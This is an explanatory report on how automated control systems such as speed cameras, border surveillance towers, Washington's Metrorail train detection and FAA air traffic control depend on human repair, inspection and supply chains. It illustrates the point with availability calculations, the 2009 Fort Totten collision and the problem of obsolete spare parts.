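# How automated control systems depend on human maintenance and supply chains

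## What an automated system needs from people

An automated control system is a machine or network that senses a situation and acts on it without a person deciding each case. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and switches the boiler on or off. Larger systems time traffic signals, monitor borders, guide weapons and manage computer networks. These systems work only while people repair them, make their parts and run the power and communications they use.

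Automated enforcement is the use of an automated control system to detect, prevent or punish breaches of a rule. A ticket gate at a railway station prevents breaches by staying shut until the passenger presents a valid ticket. A speed camera lets a speeding driver pass, and the driver is punished later with a fine sent by post.

Maintenance means keeping a machine in working order or restoring it to working order. A cyclist who oils the chain and patches a tyre is doing maintenance. A supply chain is the people and firms who make a product, make what goes into it, and deliver it to whoever uses it. The cyclist's new inner tube comes from a shop, which bought it from a wholesaler, which bought it from a factory, which bought its rubber from someone else, and the cyclist has probably never heard of most of them.

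A system is brittle if it works normally until a disturbance passes some limit and then loses most of its function at once. A car runs as well on its last litre of petrol as on a full tank, then stops when the petrol runs out. A woollen jumper is not brittle in this sense, because it can wear thin at the elbows for years and still be worn.

### One camera post, from radar to fine

Speed cameras are a convenient example because cities publish the contracts, laws and budgets behind them. The City of Bellevue's *Speed Safety Camera Expansion* (2026) is an $11.2 million contract between the Washington State city and the camera firm Verra Mobility. Under the contract, a camera system consists of one or more cameras, a radar or other sensor, a processing unit, communications equipment, wiring, sometimes a strobe light, and the pole, cabinet and brackets that support the equipment.

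The radar measures the speed of a passing car, and the processing unit compares the reading with a threshold. In San Francisco the threshold is 11 miles per hour over the limit, according to the *Surveillance Impact Report* that the city's transport agency, SFMTA, wrote before choosing a vendor. The system records nothing about cars below the threshold. If a car is above it, the camera photographs the rear number plate, and the unit sends the picture and the radar reading over the mobile phone network to back-office software.

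People then take over, at least in the United States. The Federal Highway Administration's *Speed Safety Camera Program Planning and Operations Guide* (2023) describes the usual sequence. A reviewer checks that only one vehicle was in the detection zone and that the plate is legible. Some places require two reviewers, with a supervisor to settle disagreements. Somebody then looks up the owner in the state's vehicle records, and the fine goes out.

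By the strict definition, an American speed camera automates only the photograph, because a person still decides each fine. The federal *Guide* describes a more automated system in France, where a national centre automatically processes offences from thousands of cameras. The roadside equipment needs maintenance in both countries.

### What the post consumes

San Francisco's camera programme depends on a vendor, the city and an independent laboratory. The vendor owns the cameras, and the city owns the streetlight poles they are mounted on. After choosing Verra Mobility as the vendor, SFMTA proposed a six-year contract worth up to $7,425,000 for the firm to design, build, operate and maintain the system. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023), which authorised the programme, the city must ensure that each system is inspected at least every 60 days, and an independent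 laboratory must calibrate each camera at least once a year. Calibration means checking an instrument's readings against a known standard and correcting any drift.

With the maintenance terms from Bellevue added, the list for one post looks like this:

| What the post uses | What it is for | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Runs the radar, camera, processor and modem | The local grid, by way of a city streetlight pole |
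| Communications | Carries pictures and readings to the back office | A mobile phone network |
| Spare parts | Replace components that fail | The vendor, which buys some hardware from other firms |
| Software updates | Correct errors and close security holes | The vendor, which licenses some software from other firms |
| Calibration | Shows that the speed reading is right | An independent laboratory |
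| Inspection and repair visits | Find faults and fix them | The vendor's technicians |

Losing these supplies affects the system at very different speeds. If the electricity is cut, a post without a battery stops at once. If calibration is cancelled, the camera keeps measuring and photographing, but within a year the city no longer meets the legal condition for using it. If deliveries of spare parts stop, nothing happens until something breaks. A post with no spares behind it looks the same from the pavement as one with a full store, so a system can become brittle without anybody noticing.

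A camera can also be shut down when nothing is broken. Either side may end the Bellevue contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Verra Mobility then switches off every camera on the date the contract ends and collects its equipment. The company only licenses its software to the city, so the city keeps little beyond its own data.

### Operators, maintainers and makers

The people behind a post do three kinds of work, often for different employers. Operators watch the system's output, confirm violations, deal with appeals, and take over if the system stops. Maintainers keep it working. Makers produce what the maintainers use, such as circuit boards, test instruments, and software.

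Automation usually removes most or all of a system's operators, but people are still needed to build and maintain it. San Francisco planned to cover its 33 sites with nine existing employees: six parking control officers, a citations clerk, a hearing officer and a planner. Stationing one patrol officer at each site would take 33 people for a single shift. SFMTA put the yearly cost at $3.1 million. Pay and benefits for the nine employees made up $1.4 million of that, and the other $1.7 million, more than half, was for outside professional services.

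On the US border with Mexico, one government agency operates the surveillance towers and another maintains them. The towers' cameras let the Border Patrol survey large areas "without having to commit hundreds of agents in vehicles", a phrase Green, Higgins and Bishop (2024) quoted in a letter from a committee of the House of Representatives. People still watch these cameras, so they are less automatic than a speed camera, but they need far fewer people than patrols do. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, maintains the towers. In *US border surveillance towers face significant operational failures*, TechRadar blamed slow repairs on this division of work. A leaked memo had reported that about 150 of the 500 cameras were not working.

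The makers are harder to identify, even for people in the trade. In its annual report for 2025, Verra Mobility says its hardware is partly its own, partly bought from others and partly developed jointly, and its software is a mixture of in-house and licensed code. Its contracts for the outside items may expire or come up for renegotiation. It also lists its reliance on specialised third-party providers among the risks to its business. Companies list such risks with legal concerns in mind, so the entry isn't a sign of trouble, but it does confirm that a city that hires Verra Mobility also depends on businesses with which it has no agreement. If one of them stops making a component, the city may find out only when a technician can't get a replacement.

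### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the operators who stay on after automation are in an awkward position. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

She first argues that a designer who regards human operators as inefficient and unreliable will try to replace them with automation. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer has given little thought to how anyone is supposed to do them.

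The operator of an automated system usually still has to watch that it is working, and to take over, or call someone who can, when it is not. Taking over requires skill. Bainbridge cites studies of plant operators moving a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators did it in few actions, and the output moved smoothly to the new level. With inexperienced operators, the output swung back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine do the work may now be an inexperienced one. When the operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the task requires more skill than usual from someone who has had little recent practice.

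Knowledge of the plant fades too. People recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge observed that the people monitoring the automated plants of her day were former manual operators who had brought their skills with them. Their successors would never have run a plant by hand, so nobody could expect them to have the same skills.

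Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking control of it. Research on vigilance has found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but someone then has to notice when an alarm is not working.

As remedies, Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. This leads to her last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to find out where the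 ironies persisted, in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*

Bainbridge wrote about operators, and her evidence comes from control rooms and vigilance tests. She discusses maintenance mainly in her opening paragraph, where she quotes a 1975 observation by Bibby and colleagues that even highly automated electric power networks need people to supervise, maintain and improve them. Still, it seems reasonable to extend her argument to maintainers, since people get worse at tasks they seldom do, whatever their job. Maintainers do have an advantage over the lone operator of a reliable plant. If they look after many identical machines, something is always broken, so they get plenty of practice at the common repairs, though they may forget how to do the rare ones.

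### An invented network of 500 posts

The following example, which later calculations also use, shows how large the gap between common and rare repairs can be. All of its numbers are invented. A network has 500 unattended camera posts, and each post fails on average once per 2,000 working hours (its mean time between failures). Each post has one control board, the circuit board that runs everything else in the cabinet, and 2% of these boards fail each year. For comparison, the City of San Francisco reported 56 cameras at 33 locations in *Mayor Lurie Celebrates 80% Decline in Speeding After One Year*, so the imaginary network has about fifteen times as many sites.

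A year has 8,760 hours. If the posts run day and night and technicians fix each fault quickly, the yearly totals are:

- failures of all kinds: 500 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 = 2,190, or six a day
- control board failures: 500 × 0.02 = 10, or fewer than one a month

Technicians in this network will be very good at fixing ordinary faults such as dirty lenses, loose connectors and frozen modems, but in a crew of ten, each would replace a control board only about once a year. The board's maker sells this customer just ten replacements a year, so it has little reason to keep a production line open.

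A crew with enough people and parts can keep up with six failures a day. If half the technicians leave, or the company that makes the board closes, the posts keep failing at the same rate but repairs fall behind. Drivers won't complain, because a dead speed camera fails open and lets everyone through. When human support weakens like this, how fast does the system fail, and can people restore it afterwards?

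## Repair, inspection and faults that raise no alarm

When human support for an automated system weakens, how fast the system fails depends largely on how long each broken machine waits for repair. Engineers measure the result as availability, the share of time a machine is in working order. For a large group of identical machines, availability is also the share working at any moment.

### Availability and the repair queue

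A machine that people look after goes through the same cycle again and again. It works, fails, waits for a crew and parts, and returns to service after the hands-on repair. Availability is the working part of the cycle divided by the whole cycle:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + repair time + waiting time)

Posts in the invented network work for an average of 2,000 hours between failures. Suppose a technician takes 72 hours to arrive with the right part and 8 hours to make the repair. Availability is then 2,000 ÷ 2,080, or 96%, and about 481 of the 500 posts are working at any moment. If the wait grows to 30 days, availability falls to 2,000 ÷ 2,728, or 73%, and only about 367 posts are working. The longer wait causes the whole drop, since the posts fail no more often and the repair still takes 8 hours. Repairing the posts twice as fast would save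 only 4 of the 728 hours each post is down, and availability would still be 73%.

If nobody repairs anything and a post is equally likely to fail in any hour, whatever its age, the share still working after t hours is e^(−t/2,000). Half the posts stop within 58 days, 11% still work after six months, and about six posts are left after a year. Parts that wear out, such as fans and batteries, do not fit this assumption. Few of them fail early, and then many fail at about the same age.

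The formula takes the waiting time as given, but in practice the wait depends on how many crews there are. With all 500 posts running, six fail each day. If the crews can repair only four a day, the backlog at first grows by two a day. A broken post can't fail again, though, so new failures become rarer as the backlog grows. Each working post fails 0.012 times a day on average (24 ÷ 2,000), and the backlog stops growing when:

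working posts × 0.012 = 4, so working posts = 333

The other 167 posts are waiting for repair. As the crews finish four a day, the average wait is about 42 days.

Losing a third of the necessary repair capacity therefore puts a third of the network's posts out of service, gradually over several months. Recovery is also slow. Six repairs a day is just enough to keep 500 posts running, so crews restored to that rate would still have half the backlog left after 58 days. Crews able to make eight repairs a day would clear all of it in that time.

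### The towers on the Mexican border

About 150 of the 500 cameras on the Border Patrol's towers were out in October 2024, according to a leaked memo that NBC News obtained. Availability was therefore about 70%, a little below that of the invented network with a 30-day wait. KYMA's *30% of U.S. border cameras are broken, according to a memo* reports that the memo blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had "internal problems" meeting the Border Patrol's needs.

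Two days after NBC's story, the House Homeland Security Committee (2024) reported a much higher failure rate in a letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Its sources had said that more than 66% of the cameras in the Remote Video Surveillance System Upgrade programme were not working, and that several towers had been out of service for more than a year. The committee acknowledged that its numbers differed from NBC's. Both could be right if the programme covers only some of the 500 cameras.

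The committee's figure deserves some caution. It came from anonymous sources, and the committee's Republican leaders used the same letter to attack the administration's border policy three weeks before a presidential election. But they also asked for the towers' daily availability reports for three dates between 2021 and 2024, which could show whether the figure was right. By 31 October the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had handed over no documents, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2024) issued a subpoena.

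The FAA hired contractors to do the repairs under its agreement with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, so a Border Patrol agent with a blank screen depended on another agency's contractors. Reason (2024) noted that the agencies have different priorities, and a broken camera in the Texas desert does not delay flights. The FAA had described the arrangement as a success. Its *Partnership Provides Protection from Potential Threats* presents the Logistics Center's work with CBP as improving surveillance across the country and describes plans for a test tower where FAA engineers could practise maintenance.

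People disagreed about why the cameras had failed. Henry Cuellar, a Texas congressman, said the cameras were the latest available and the problem was maintenance, according to Tickle the Wire's *Border Security at Risk as One-Third of Surveillance Cameras Fail*. A CBP spokesperson said many of the cameras were nearing the end of their planned life. Cuellar was blaming the waiting time in the formula, which more crews would reduce. CBP was blaming the time between failures, and fixing that would require new equipment. EFF, a digital rights group that criticizes border surveillance, argued that people who follow the subject had known about such failures for decades. The Dallas Express reported that more than 150 repair requests remained open even after some repairs.

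Public figures on how many of the cameras have worked since then are hard to find, but purchasing records show that the work continued. The FAA sought bids, apparently in 2025 judging by the reference number, to install equipment on a tower in the Border Patrol's Del Rio sector in Texas. In February 2026, DHS's *Consolidated Towers and Surveillance Equipment Delivery Order 2* (2026) announced a planned contract for tower supplies and services until May 2030. Neither document shows whether repairs have become faster.

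The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in its *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) that some purchasing programmes elsewhere in DHS had lost as much as 20% of their staff. On the Canadian border, the Border Patrol added 28 camera towers and 1,450 ground sensors between 2019 and 2024. The staffing rate for the specialists who monitor such equipment fell over the same period, according to MacLeod (2026) in *Northern Border Security*. Availability figures would not reflect that fall, because a camera would count as available even if nobody were watching it.

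### Faults that nobody sees

A hidden fault raises no alarm. Unlike a dead camera, which leaves a blank screen, it shows only when somebody tests the machine or needs it. If each post in the invented network had a backup battery, a post with a dead battery would behave exactly like the others as long as the mains supply worked.

Two numbers determine how many of the batteries are dead at a given moment: the fault rate r and the time between tests T. Right after a test, every battery works, because the technician has replaced any dead ones. The chance that a particular battery has died then rises steadily, reaching about rT just before the next test. Its average over the whole interval is half of that:

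average chance that the battery is already dead ≈ rT ÷ 2

The approximation works while rT is small. For longer intervals it runs too high, because it counts batteries that are already dead as if they could die again. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ rT. With one fault per 100,000 hours, the exact results are:

| Time between tests | Average chance that a battery is dead | Dead batteries among 500 posts, on average | Chance just before the next test |
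|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.7% | 4 | 1.4% |
| 1 year | 4% | 21 | 8% |
| 5 years | 19% | 95 | 35% |

At one fault per 100,000 hours, a battery fails less than once in eleven years, fifty times less often than a post has an ordinary failure. Yet if the batteries are tested every five years, nearly a fifth of them are dead at any moment, because nobody replaces a dead battery until the next test. During a long power cut, the posts with dead batteries would all stop at once. A system can become brittle in this way while its daily availability figures stay good.

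The formula also applies only if the test can find the fault. If the technician checks the battery's voltage but never puts it under load, a battery that has lost most of its capacity may pass every time. For that kind of fault, T is the whole life of the battery, however often the technician checks it. If no test could detect a fault that occurred at the same rate, it would be present in 93% of machines after thirty years.

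### How Metrorail detected its trains

On 22 June 2009, a train on Washington's Metrorail ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and emergency services took 52 others to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, traced the crash to a hidden fault in the equipment that detected trains. The account below follows the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

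Metrorail's track consists of about 3,000 electrically separate blocks. A transmitter at one end of each block sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. As long as the signal arrives, it keeps a relay (an electromagnetic switch) raised, and the control system treats the block as empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal away from the receiver. The relay drops, and the system treats the block as occupied.

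The control system sends each train a maximum speed, which falls to zero if the track ahead is occupied. It sends these commands only to blocks of track that it counts as occupied, and a train that receives no command stops.

The design is fail-closed. If a transmitter dies or a wire breaks, the signal disappears just as it does when a train arrives, so the system treats the block as occupied and trains stop. This is a nuisance, and staff soon hear about it. The dangerous fault is the reverse, in which a signal reaches the receiver while a train is on the block.

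### A false signal

This happened on a 738-foot block of track called B2-304. Its transmitter and receiver circuits sat on metal racks in a control room at Fort Totten station. The transmitter's amplifier produced unwanted pulses, called parasitic oscillation. These reached the receiver through the racks rather than the rails, so a train on the track could not divert them. The pulses were synchronized with the real signal, and when they were strong enough they held the relay up.

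The strength of the pulses depended on the transmitter's power setting. In the investigators' tests, the fault appeared at 55% power, but not at 30% or 60%. The transmitter ran at 30% until 17 June, when a crew replaced its impedance bond, the unit between the rails that feeds the signal into them. To make the relay pick up when the block was empty, the crew had to raise the power to 55%. From then on, almost every train that crossed B2-304 went undetected.

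For five days the fault caused no accident. Each train lost its speed command when it entered the block and began to slow, but rolled into the next block, which detected it. On 22 June, train 214 was following another train closely and entered block B2-304 at only about 25 miles per hour. It stopped with its whole length inside the block. Train 112, under automatic control, had also stopped some distance behind. After about 17 seconds the system commanded it to go at 55 miles per hour.

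The driver of train 112 applied the emergency brake, though investigators could not tell how quickly she reacted. She would have had a full view of the stopped train from 470 feet away, but even if she had braked at that instant, her train would have hit it at about 24 miles per hour. The NTSB calculated from the damage that the actual speed was 49 miles per hour.

### Parts from two makers

The new bond was made by Union Switch & Signal (US&S), while the transmitter and receiver circuits were made by General Railway Signal (GRS), which Alstom had since bought. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metrorail, was replacing the GRS equipment because it was ageing and spare parts were no longer available. WMATA crews installed the US&S bonds first and a contractor replaced the GRS circuits later, so each block ran for a while with equipment from both manufacturers.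 The contractor was due to replace the circuits for B2-304 in the week of the crash.

Many people at WMATA suspected the mixture of different makers' parts. Technicians said that new bonds always brought trouble, and Alstom had warned its customers in 2004 against combining its products with other firms' parts. But the NTSB concluded that the mixture did not cause the accident. The pulses appeared with either maker's bond, and even with no bond connected. WMATA later found similar pulses reaching the receiver in 82 blocks, all of which used only GRS parts, while 26 blocks with mixed parts detected trains normally.

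The bond replacement was routine, part of a programme to renew old equipment, but it led the crew to raise the power. The new setting was well within the equipment's limits and would have been harmless if the GRS circuits had been sound. But those circuits had a latent fault, which became deadly when the extra power made the pulses strong enough to hide a train.

### Why the checks found nothing

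GRS told its customers to check the circuits every three months by measuring voltages, frequencies and the sensitivity of the receiver. These readings do not show the shape of the signal, which would have revealed the pulses. One check called for an oscilloscope, an instrument that draws a signal's shape on a screen, but only to read a voltage. The NTSB concluded that a technician who followed the manufacturer's procedures would not have found the fault. The manufacturer had known that its amplifiers could oscillate continuously, and considered this harmless.

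After the crash, WMATA's engineers wrote a test to detect the pulses directly. In late 2009 technicians used it on 1,482 blocks and found 82 faulty, eight of which needed immediate correction. The engineers also wanted to modify a circuit board to stop the pulses. Alstom replied that it had not been able to analyse the change and could not approve it, and WMATA dropped the idea.

WMATA also had a simpler test. A technician connects the rails with a shunt, a wire or resistor that has the same electrical effect as a train's axle, and checks that the relay drops. The standard procedure, which dated from 1982, required only one shunt, ten feet from the transmitter end. A maintenance crew tested B2-304 this way the day after the bond replacement, and the block passed. After the crash, B2-304 reliably detected a shunt near the transmitter but not one in the middle of the block.

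### The lesson of 2005

WMATA had known for four years that this test was inadequate. On 7 June 2005, in a tunnel near Rosslyn station, a block failed to detect two stopped trains in succession. Each time, the driver of the following train saw the danger and braked by hand. One stopped about 50 feet short of the train ahead, and the other about 20 feet short.

WMATA's engineers discovered that a block could pass the test at its ends and still fail to detect a train in the middle. They never established why, but they replaced every component of the Rosslyn block, and within two weeks WMATA issued a bulletin requiring a test with a shunt in the middle as well. One engineer kept the old circuits in his office. When investigators tested them in 2009, they found the same kind of pulses as at Fort Totten. According to stored data, the Rosslyn block had intermittently failed to detect trains since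 at least 1988, when the surviving records begin.

The new test would have exposed the fault in B2-304. Investigators asked five technicians and one supervisor about the 2005 bulletin. All six had been working on train control at the time, but none knew of it. WMATA's practice was to have employees sign for each bulletin, but it kept the signatures for only two years, so nobody could establish afterwards who had received this one. The 1982 procedure remained in use, and its record form had boxes for shunts at the two ends but none for the middle. A replacement procedure with three shunts was still an unapproved draft in June 2009.

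The leader of the crew that installed the new bond said she had tested the block in three places, as a personal preference. The NTSB doubted that she had tested the middle, because its own tests there failed every time.

The engineers had also written software in 2005 that searched the stored data for vanished trains. After about a year, they handed it to the maintenance department and recommended running it monthly. Managers later said staff had done so, but WMATA found no records of it.

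### Eight thousand alarms a week

The fault at Fort Totten did raise an alarm. About 8,000 times a week, or nearly once a minute, the control centre's software flagged blocks that seemed empty or occupied when they should not have been. Roughly 100 faulty blocks produced most of these alarms. WMATA had classed the alarms as minor, so the software deleted each one after 60 seconds if no controller had responded. Bainbridge had warned that someone must notice when an alarm stops working, but these alarms worked and there were too many of them to be useful. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger.

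After the installation on 17 June, B2-304 also kept flickering between occupied and empty with no train nearby. The crew reported this, and the maintenance desk opened a work order at 6:50 that morning, but nobody had acted on it by the time of the crash. In those five days, WMATA's staff completed 39 orders for preventive maintenance and nine for repairs, most of them for problems that stopped controllers from setting routes for trains. A supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains."

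A repair queue ordered this way favours faults that cause delays. Most faults in a fail-closed system stop trains, which brings technicians quickly, but trains keep moving when the system wrongly registers a block as empty. When crews are short of time, such a fault can easily end up last in the queue.

Another Fort Totten block, B1-245, began losing trains after a bond replacement in December 2007. Over the next sixteen months technicians changed its bonds four more times, adjusting and testing the block after each change, but it kept losing trains until August 2009, when new US&S circuits replaced the GRS ones.

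### Sixteen years of manual driving

After the crash, WMATA had its drivers control acceleration and braking on every train. It could make the change at once and keep the railway running because each train already carried a driver. Manual operation still depended partly on the faulty equipment, since trains received speed limits through the same track blocks. The train that stopped undetected at Fort Totten had been under manual control.

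The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), the system's safety regulator, allowed automatic operation to resume on the Red Line from 9 December 2024, according to its *Red Blue Green and Yellow Line ATO Inspection* (2025). Automatic service began there on 15 December. According to Vantuono's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*, the Yellow and Green lines followed on 23 May 2025 and the other three lines on 15 June, sixteen years after the suspension.

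After the return to automatic operation, Red Line trains overran their stopping points at stations about 220 times between December 2024 and April 2025, compared with 144 times on the whole network in 2023. According to The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours, automatic train operation* (2025), a safety watchdog advised in April against extending automatic operation to other lines. In the first ten days of later tests on the Yellow and Green lines, overruns were 37% lower than on the Red Line, though that is a short trial. In Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025), WMATA said that automatic trains had caused no safety issues and passed no red signals since December.

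The drivers have stayed on board. According to WTOP's *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines*, they work the doors, make announcements and watch the track, and they take over in bad weather, near construction work and where trains in both directions share one track. Taking over gives them some of the regular practice at manual control that Bainbridge recommended.

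## When spare parts are no longer made

Metrorail was replacing its old train-detection circuits in 2009 partly because it could no longer buy spares for them. Engineers call a part obsolete once its maker has stopped producing or supporting it, even if thousands still work well. In the availability formula, the wait for an obsolete part has no upper limit, and hiring more technicians does not shorten it.

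### Why control systems outlive their parts

Semiconductor firms design chips mainly for manufacturers of phones, computers and cars. When those customers move to a newer chip, the firms stop making the old one, often after only a few years on sale. Railways, radars and power stations run for decades, but their owners buy chips in small quantities and so have little influence over the decision.

One missing component can stop production of a whole board. Suppose a board uses 100 different components, and each has an independent 5% chance of going out of production in any year. On average, five will go out of production in the first year, and the chance that all 100 will still be in production at the end of it is 0.95^100, or less than 1%.

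Peter Sandborn, an engineer at the University of Maryland, calls this kind of equipment "sustainment-dominated" because keeping it going costs more than buying it. He has described a naval sonar system in which more than 70% of the off-the-shelf electronic parts were obsolete before the first system was installed.

*Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages*, a US Defense Department guidebook known as SD-22, advises managers of weapons programmes to track the parts in each system and watch for signs that a supplier is about to stop making one, because the cheapest remedies are available only for a short time. A chip maker commonly allows about six months for final orders.

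### Buying the last boards

An owner who learns in time that a part will be discontinued can make a last-time buy, a single purchase of all the spares they expect to need after production ends. To choose the quantity, the owner has to guess how long the system will stay in use and how often the part will fail.

A hypothetical city's camera network uses an average of ten control boards a year. To keep it running for another 15 years, the city will need 150 boards on average, but a stock of exactly 150 has almost an even chance of running out early. If the boards fail independently, the total needed follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, or about 12 boards here. Adding 1.645 standard deviations to the average gives a stock of about 170 boards, which has a 95% probability of being enough.

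That 95% allows for bad luck but not for a wrong failure rate. Suppose ageing doubles the rate after year 8:

- years 1 to 8: 8 × 10 = 80 boards used, leaving 90
- from year 9: 20 boards used each year, so the last 90 go in 4.5 years

The stock runs out in the middle of year 13. The city would have needed 220 boards on average to cover the full 15 years, and about 245 to be 95% sure of having enough. The mistake is hard to catch because the first eight years go to plan, and by year 9 the production line has long been closed.

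Sandborn and his colleagues size the purchase by balancing the cost of buying too many parts against the cost of buying too few. If a board costs $2,000 (another invented figure), the 75 boards that the city failed to buy would have cost $150,000. Redesigning an assembly costs about $1 million, according to SD-22's averages from the 2010s, so buying too many is often cheaper than buying too few. Overbuying is still risky, since boards can deteriorate in storage and leftover stock is worthless if the city scraps its cameras early.

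### Substitutes, copies and redesigns

An owner who missed the last order date can look for a substitute, a part from another maker with the same size, connections and function. By SD-22's averages, this costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. But two parts with matching data sheets may differ in a way that nobody wrote down. At Fort Totten, for example, another maker's bond needed a higher power setting, which brought out the hidden fault. Dealers in old stock may still have the original part, but some of what they sell is used or counterfeit.

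If no substitute exists, engineers can emulate the part by designing a modern component that responds to every input as the old one did, leaving the rest of the machine unchanged. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, has long run a programme to do this for obsolete microcircuits. But developing a new component can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even if the owner needs only a few dozen. The engineers must also know exactly how the original behaved, including any timing quirks that the old software relied on.

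A redesign replaces the whole board, or the whole system, with one made from current parts. It is the most expensive choice, and for safety equipment a regulator may have to approve the result. The new board's components will also go out of production, so Sandborn's planning method schedules redesigns at intervals, with last-time buys large enough to last from one to the next. The stock is adequate only if the next redesign is finished on time.

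### Taking posts apart

Cannibalisation means taking parts from one machine to keep another working. Once the camera network has used its last spare board, 4% of the working boards fail each year and nothing replaces them. Technicians can only move boards between posts, so the number of working posts t years after the last spare is used is at most 500 × e^(−0.04t). That leaves about 452 at the end of year 15 and 370 at the end of year 20. Because boards are the only missing part, cannibalisation only lets the city choose which posts to lose. For example, it might keep the cameras outside schools and give up those on quiet roads.

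Cannibalisation keeps more posts working when spares for more than one part have run out. Suppose spare radars run out at the same time as spare boards, and radars, like boards, fail at 4% a year. A post stops when either part fails. If the technicians leave broken posts alone, about 274 posts still work at the end of year 20. If they move good radars from posts with failed boards to posts with failed radars, about 370 still work.

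Each repair takes extra labour because a part must be removed from one post and fitted at another, and old connectors may break in the process. A stripped post cannot work again until every missing part is replaced.

This decline is slow because the network has 500 identical posts. An owner with a single machine, such as the central computer of a subway, has no others to strip for parts, and the first failure without a spare may stop the whole system.

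### Air traffic control

The FAA, whose contractors repaired the border towers, has trouble finding parts for its own equipment. In January 2023 it halted departures across the United States for about two hours after an outage in a system, now over 30 years old, that sends safety notices to flight crews. It then assessed all 138 of its air traffic control systems. In *Air Traffic Control* (2024), Walsh, a director at GAO, told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had rated 51 of them unsustainable and 54 potentially unsustainable. FAA officials blamed missing parts and the retirement of technicians who knew the old equipment. The FAA had problems with spare parts for 61 of those 105 systems and with finding people with the right expertise for 62.

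A system can be rated unsustainable without being about to fail. The ratings reflect shortages of spares, money and capability, so even a fairly new system can get a poor rating. Six of the 105 systems were more than 60 years old, but one of the 17 of most concern to GAO had been in use for only two years. FAA officials said they had enough backup systems to avoid a catastrophe.

GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) found that none of those 17 systems would have a finished replacement for at least six years. Some replacements were 10 to 13 years away, and four of the systems had no replacement project.

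Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators in May 2025 that the FAA had bought replacement parts on eBay and tried 3D printing when eBay had none, according to CBS News' *FAA has used eBay, 3D printers to replace parts for aging systems*. In CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions*, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department said that one maker of replacement parts had been out of business for over a decade.

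Some FAA facilities still use floppy disks, which went out of production more than ten years ago. Hackaday's *US Air Traffic Control Is Finally Phasing Out The Floppy* (2026) explains that staff carry the disks from machine to machine to update the screens on which controllers look up charts, weather and notices, but that the disks have no direct part in guiding aircraft. Hackaday also reports that maintaining older systems takes 92% of the FAA's facilities and equipment budget, which leaves little to replace them.

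### The replacement plan of May 2025

The FAA has been trying to modernise since 1982, when it expected to spend about $10 billion and see the full benefits by the late 1990s. By 1995 the estimate had reached $36 billion, according to Walsh. Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push* reported, citing an inspector general's findings, that a later programme, NextGen, achieved only 16% of its expected benefits.

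Duffy announced the next attempt, the Brand New Air Traffic Control System, in May 2025, and Congress provided $12.5 billion for it that July. In its *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet* (2025), the FAA promises the new system by the end of 2028. But according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), that deadline applies only to phase 1, which covers communications, surveillance, weather and training systems. New automation to track aircraft belongs to phase 2, for which the FAA has set no start or end date.

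Parts of phase 1 have moved quickly. By May 2026 the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 copper lines with fibre-optic cable. Fortune (2026) reported that by the summer of 2028 two contractors would replace 612 radars dating from the 1980s. The FAA is due to retire its floppy disks by September 2028, six years earlier than it had planned (Gil, 2026, *FAA Plans to Retire Floppy Disks by 2028*). It awarded the contract for the new displays in 2020.

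The programme's cost and management are less settled. In September 2026 the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told lawmakers that phase 1 would cost $16 billion, according to AVweb's *Bedford*. The FAA is covering the funding gap from its facilities and equipment budget, which also pays to maintain the old systems. GAO found that the agency had no reliable estimate of the programme's lifetime cost and had not combined its 11,389 project schedules into one, so projects had planned work at the same sites without coordinating it. The FAA was also reportedly considering a smaller role for Peraton, the firm it had hired for $1.5 billion to integrate the new systems, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor*.

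Delays like those of the earlier programmes would make any last-time buy too small. In the invented network, if the replacement arrives at the end of year 20 instead of year 15, 370 posts will be working when it arrives instead of 452.

### San Francisco's train control

San Francisco installed the automatic train control in its Market Street subway in 1998, using 1980s technology, and expected it to last 20 to 25 years. Manufacturers no longer make some of its parts, according to SFMTA's *Train Control Upgrade Project*. Trains' *San Francisco Muni to replace floppy-disk train control system* reported that staff load the software from 5¼-inch floppy disks every morning.

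In January 2025 San Francisco's transport agency finalised a $212 million contract with Hitachi Rail for a new system. The contract includes 20 years of support, according to GovTech's *S.F. Muni OKs $212M Technology to Replace Floppy Disks*. This should make Hitachi responsible for dealing with at least some future obsolescence.

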